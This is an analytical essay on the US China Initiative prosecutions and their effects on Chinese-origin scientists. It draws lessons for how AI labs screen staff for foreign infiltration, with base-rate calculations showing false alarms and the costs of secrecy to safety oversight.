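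Some of the spying was real. Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China with his expenses paid, then asked him for increasingly sensitive information about jet engines. The FBI found out, and the engineer helped it arrange Xu's arrest in Belgium. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Another jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist who had taken secret formulas for drink-can coatings and planned to use them in a business in China.

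Many academic cases involved no theft. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly under investigation and that prosecutors charged about two dozen of them. The most prominent allegation was failure to disclose Chinese ties in applications for government grants. *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 defendants of all kinds by December 2021 and found that nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage.

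Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Chinese university from NASA. At his trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted giving the university false information that linked Hu to the Chinese military, and using false information to put him on a no-fly list. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and that September the judge acquitted him, finding no proof that he had meant to defraud NASA. Hu had lost his job by then, but the university later rehired him.

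Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over his disclosures to the Department of Energy. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped the case, admitting that they could no longer meet the burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Energy officials had told them that the department did not require Chen to disclose the ties in question.

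The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022). He said that genuine concerns had driven the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one label had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. From then on, prosecutors would look more closely at whether a researcher had intended to deceive and whether national or economic security was at stake. Researchers who voluntarily corrected a mistake in their disclosures would be less likely to face criminal charges.

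### The case for the initiative

Defenders of the initiative have good evidence about the threat. Olsen himself listed four recent espionage cases in which China targeted Americans with ties to the intelligence community, along with thefts of semiconductor technology and of seeds that had taken years to develop. The FBI's director said in 2022 that the bureau was opening an investigation linked to China about every 12 hours.

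Defenders of disclosure rules also argue that a funding agency cannot allow for a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. A lab that asks reviewers to declare outside income relies on the same principle. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, lied to investigators about his paid links to a Chinese recruitment programme, and a jury convicted him in December 2021. Defenders can add that Beijing's programmes mainly recruit people of Chinese descent, so even a fair investigator would find many of them among the suspects.

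This last point explains some of the imbalance, but it does not justify prosecuting Hu or Chen. Both cases failed because prosecutors could not prove deception, and a defendant's ancestry is not evidence of it. Prosecutors also did not need the initiative's label to bring theft cases, since they continued to bring them after it ended.

Some supporters of the China Initiative blamed politics for its closure. Ziemnick (2022), in *Department of Justice Announces the End of the China Initiative*, wrote that President Biden had felt pressure to drop the programme even before taking office. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme, but the Senate did not take it up.

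### What scientists said it did to them

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The journal *PNAS* published the study in 2023.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
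| Wished to avoid applying for federal grants (among past recipients) | 45% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

The researchers warn that these numbers probably exaggerate the damage. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest, and had no national list from which to draw a random sample. People who were upset had more reason to answer. Most respondents had also been insulted outside work in the previous year, so the initiative was only one reason to feel unwelcome. Some people who think about leaving will also end up staying.

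The same team used the affiliations listed on more than 2.3 million scientific papers to estimate departures. In most fields, the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China from the United States had already reached three to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018. It then rose faster, to five or six times that level by 2021 in fields other than the life sciences. China's research spending was attracting scientists throughout, so the initiative probably sped up a trend that would have continued without it.

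Of the 445 respondents who meant to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Disclosure rules had made them want to avoid situations that required disclosure. An AI lab could get the same result if it treated every incomplete declaration of interests as a sign of disloyalty. Staff would talk to fewer outsiders, or talk to them without reporting it.

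There is also some evidence of lost work. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined a separate set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said their research had suffered, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years. *Pandora's Box* reports that the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

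The pressure continues. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that in June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, spoke of a "China Initiative 2.0" and a large increase in investigations, most of which had not yet led to charges. Fisher sees only the people who need a lawyer, so his impression is a poor guide to how common the investigations are. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) argues that many policies besides the initiative discourage American professors from working with Chinese nationals.

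### Flagging 104 people to find four

Even an unbiased test would produce mostly false alarms, because hostile agents are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom five secretly work for an outside sponsor. A screening test catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

agents flagged = 5 × 0.80 = 4

others flagged = 4,995 × 0.02 ≈ 100

The test flags about 104 people, only four of whom are agents, so a flagged employee has a 3.8% chance of being one. The fifth agent passes and may now look more trustworthy.

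| Screening | Agents flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| The same test with false alarms cut to 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Two independent tests, both of which must flag a person | 3.2 | 2 | 62% |
| The test above, in a lab with no agents | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A second test helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If both tests flag people for having foreign relatives and travelling often, they will flag the same innocent people, and the second test will add almost nothing. The bottom row shows a lab without any agents, where a security team that flags 100 people may wrongly think it has uncovered a serious problem.

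Real tests may well be worse. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a similar example for the polygraph, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. Examiners who set the test to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 loyal employees. If they set it to fail only about 40 people in total, they would miss eight of the spies.

The test can also wrongly flag some groups more often than others, which an average error rate doesn't show. If 1,000 of the innocent employees come from one foreign country, and the test wrongly flags 6% of them and 1% of their colleagues, it still flags about 100 innocent people. But 60 of them are from that country, whose nationals make up a fifth of the workforce.

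Screening also gives an impatient manager a way to discredit a safety team's objections. If a test wrongly flags 2% of innocent people, there is a 64% chance that it flags at least one member of an innocent team of 50 (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If someone is flagged and the team opposes a release, the manager can truthfully say that security has concerns about one of its members.

Screening is still useful because it has narrowed the search from 5,000 people to 104. If quietly checking each one takes 40 hours, two investigators could finish in a year. The harm depends mostly on how the lab treats these people while the checks are under way. Suspending each of the 100 innocent employees for three months would lose 25 years of work, and their colleagues would notice who was missing.

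### What a suspicious lab gives up

American labs depend heavily on researchers from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Excluding Chinese researchers would therefore remove more than a third of this group.

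One arrest can spread suspicion to thousands of people. Six days after the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, the conservative site Hot Air published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). Later that month, the FBI was considering economic espionage charges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. But investigators accepted that he might not have acted for the Saudi authorities, according to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

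Foreign staff may also find it harder to disagree with their employer, because those who resign over a release could lose the right to live in the US as well as their salary. H-1B visas tie skilled foreign workers to a sponsoring employer, and US officials approved them for 219 Anthropic beneficiaries between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, according to Rahman (2026) in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Rahman also reports that the Trump administration has proposed ending the 60 days that these workers can stay in the country after losing a job.

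Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that labs can vet people according to risk and still recruit the world's best researchers. A lab that followed this principle would ask everyone with the same access the same questions, such as whether they have debts, undisclosed employers or relatives under pressure. Nationality could still affect the answers, since some governments threaten the families of people working abroad. Employees in that position need protection.

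Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find a lab's mistakes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish and could hold back strategically important papers for six months. Former staff said it had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because the paper might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. DeepMind's motives seem to have been mainly commercial, but limits imposed for security would make the work just as hard for outsiders to check. RAND's strictest security levels would also restrict how researchers travel and communicate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to interfere with daily work more than protecting model weights does.

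Compartmentalisation can hide a physical danger even from the people working next to it. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and found workers storing material in a way that could have set off a nuclear reaction. Nobody had told them what the material was for. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to help, and he later recalled that the army wanted to keep the workers ignorant. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he replied that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers understood the danger, and the army relented.

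A rough calculation shows the same conflict at a lab. Suppose a risk report leaves out an important finding. Each reader has a 2% chance of noticing the omission and speaking up, and a 0.1% chance of leaking the report.

| Readers | Chance that somebody challenges the omission | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

The percentages are invented, and readers who share the same assumptions will miss the same things. But if fear of suspicion halves each reader's willingness to speak up, the chance that any of 50 readers raises a challenge drops from 64% to 39%. The lab would then lose much of the benefit of openness, while the chance of a leak would stay the same.

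### What a successful infiltration would cost

Weak protection can also lead to very large losses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement would halve three times in two years, so a thief who took everything a lab had learned in that time would need only an eighth as much computing power to match it. In July 2026, former officials told Congress that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

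Weak security can also harm people. Saudi authorities arrested Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, in 2018 and later sentenced him to 20 years in prison over an anonymous satirical Twitter account. His family believes Saudi agents inside Twitter exposed him. A company that refused to look for such agents out of respect for its staff would have put its users in danger.

For safety decisions, the worst case is that an agent helps get a dangerous model released or removes safeguards against its misuse. Nobody can sensibly estimate this risk, because no such case has come to light. A very small chance of catastrophe could justify a lot of inconvenience. It is a weaker argument for measures that silence honest staff, because staff who can't warn of danger also make a catastrophe more likely.

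Some defences do more harm than others. Checking a reviewer's outside income takes a few hours and slightly reduces their privacy. Asking for a second reading of the raw results takes time and exposes those results to one more person. Treating a nationality or an opinion as a warning sign does far more harm, and it would have missed Lieber, as well as anyone a sponsor recruited for not fitting the profile.

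### Accusations in the argument over AI

All sides in the debate over AI now accuse their opponents of serving somebody else. The accusations are worth checking, since hidden sponsors do exist, but they need evidence of concealed money, instructions or identities. Showing that a conclusion helps China, Anthropic or OpenAI is not enough, because nearly every conclusion about AI helps one of them.

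When David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, he meant that it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. The worry is reasonable in general, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance teams that start-ups cannot. But Anthropic argued for regulation under its own name, so its interest was clear. California's SB 53, which it endorsed, also puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Sacks's argument was about who would gain from a law, which can be tested by reading the law. It gave no grounds for thinking that a lab employee who favoured caution was acting on someone else's behalf.

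That autumn, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab, and said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Asking who funds a campaign is fair, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. But both groups denied taking his money, and Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about the bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. No public evidence emerged that Musk directed either group, but the subpoenas showed small organisations that criticising OpenAI could leave them with legal fees.

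Critics of the China Initiative faced a cruder version. The Washington Examiner's *Biden DOJ scuttles Trump’s China crackdown* (2022) listed the Chinese Communist Party among the programme's opponents, alongside Democrats and hundreds of professors. Beijing did oppose it, as any government would. The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative* went further, accusing the Justice Department of giving in to a Chinese-American group with ties to the party. If the party had secretly funded or directed that group, that would matter in judging the group's campaign, but it would not make the professors party agents, just as Soviet approval did not make every scientist at Pugwash a Soviet agent. It also would not change the evidence in the cases against Hu and Chen.

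Governments can give their suspicions legal force, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

People who warn that China will win the race to build advanced AI also face suspicion. Sceptics say these warnings serve American companies that want less regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws and protect their right to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI signed the request, so this was ordinary lobbying, and officials could take the company's interests into account. Audiences could not do the same if influencers accepted Build American AI's reported offers and hid the payment.

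In March 2022, before the AI boom, the *Washington Post* reported that Meta had paid a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, to turn the public against TikTok, its Chinese-owned competitor. The firm placed opinion articles and letters in local newspapers across the United States without disclosing who was paying. Meta replied that all platforms should face scrutiny as they grow. The campaign was plainly an influence operation, with a hidden sponsor and a commercial motive. But members of Congress had reasons to worry about TikTok's Chinese owner that did not depend on Meta's money, and exposing the campaign did not resolve them.
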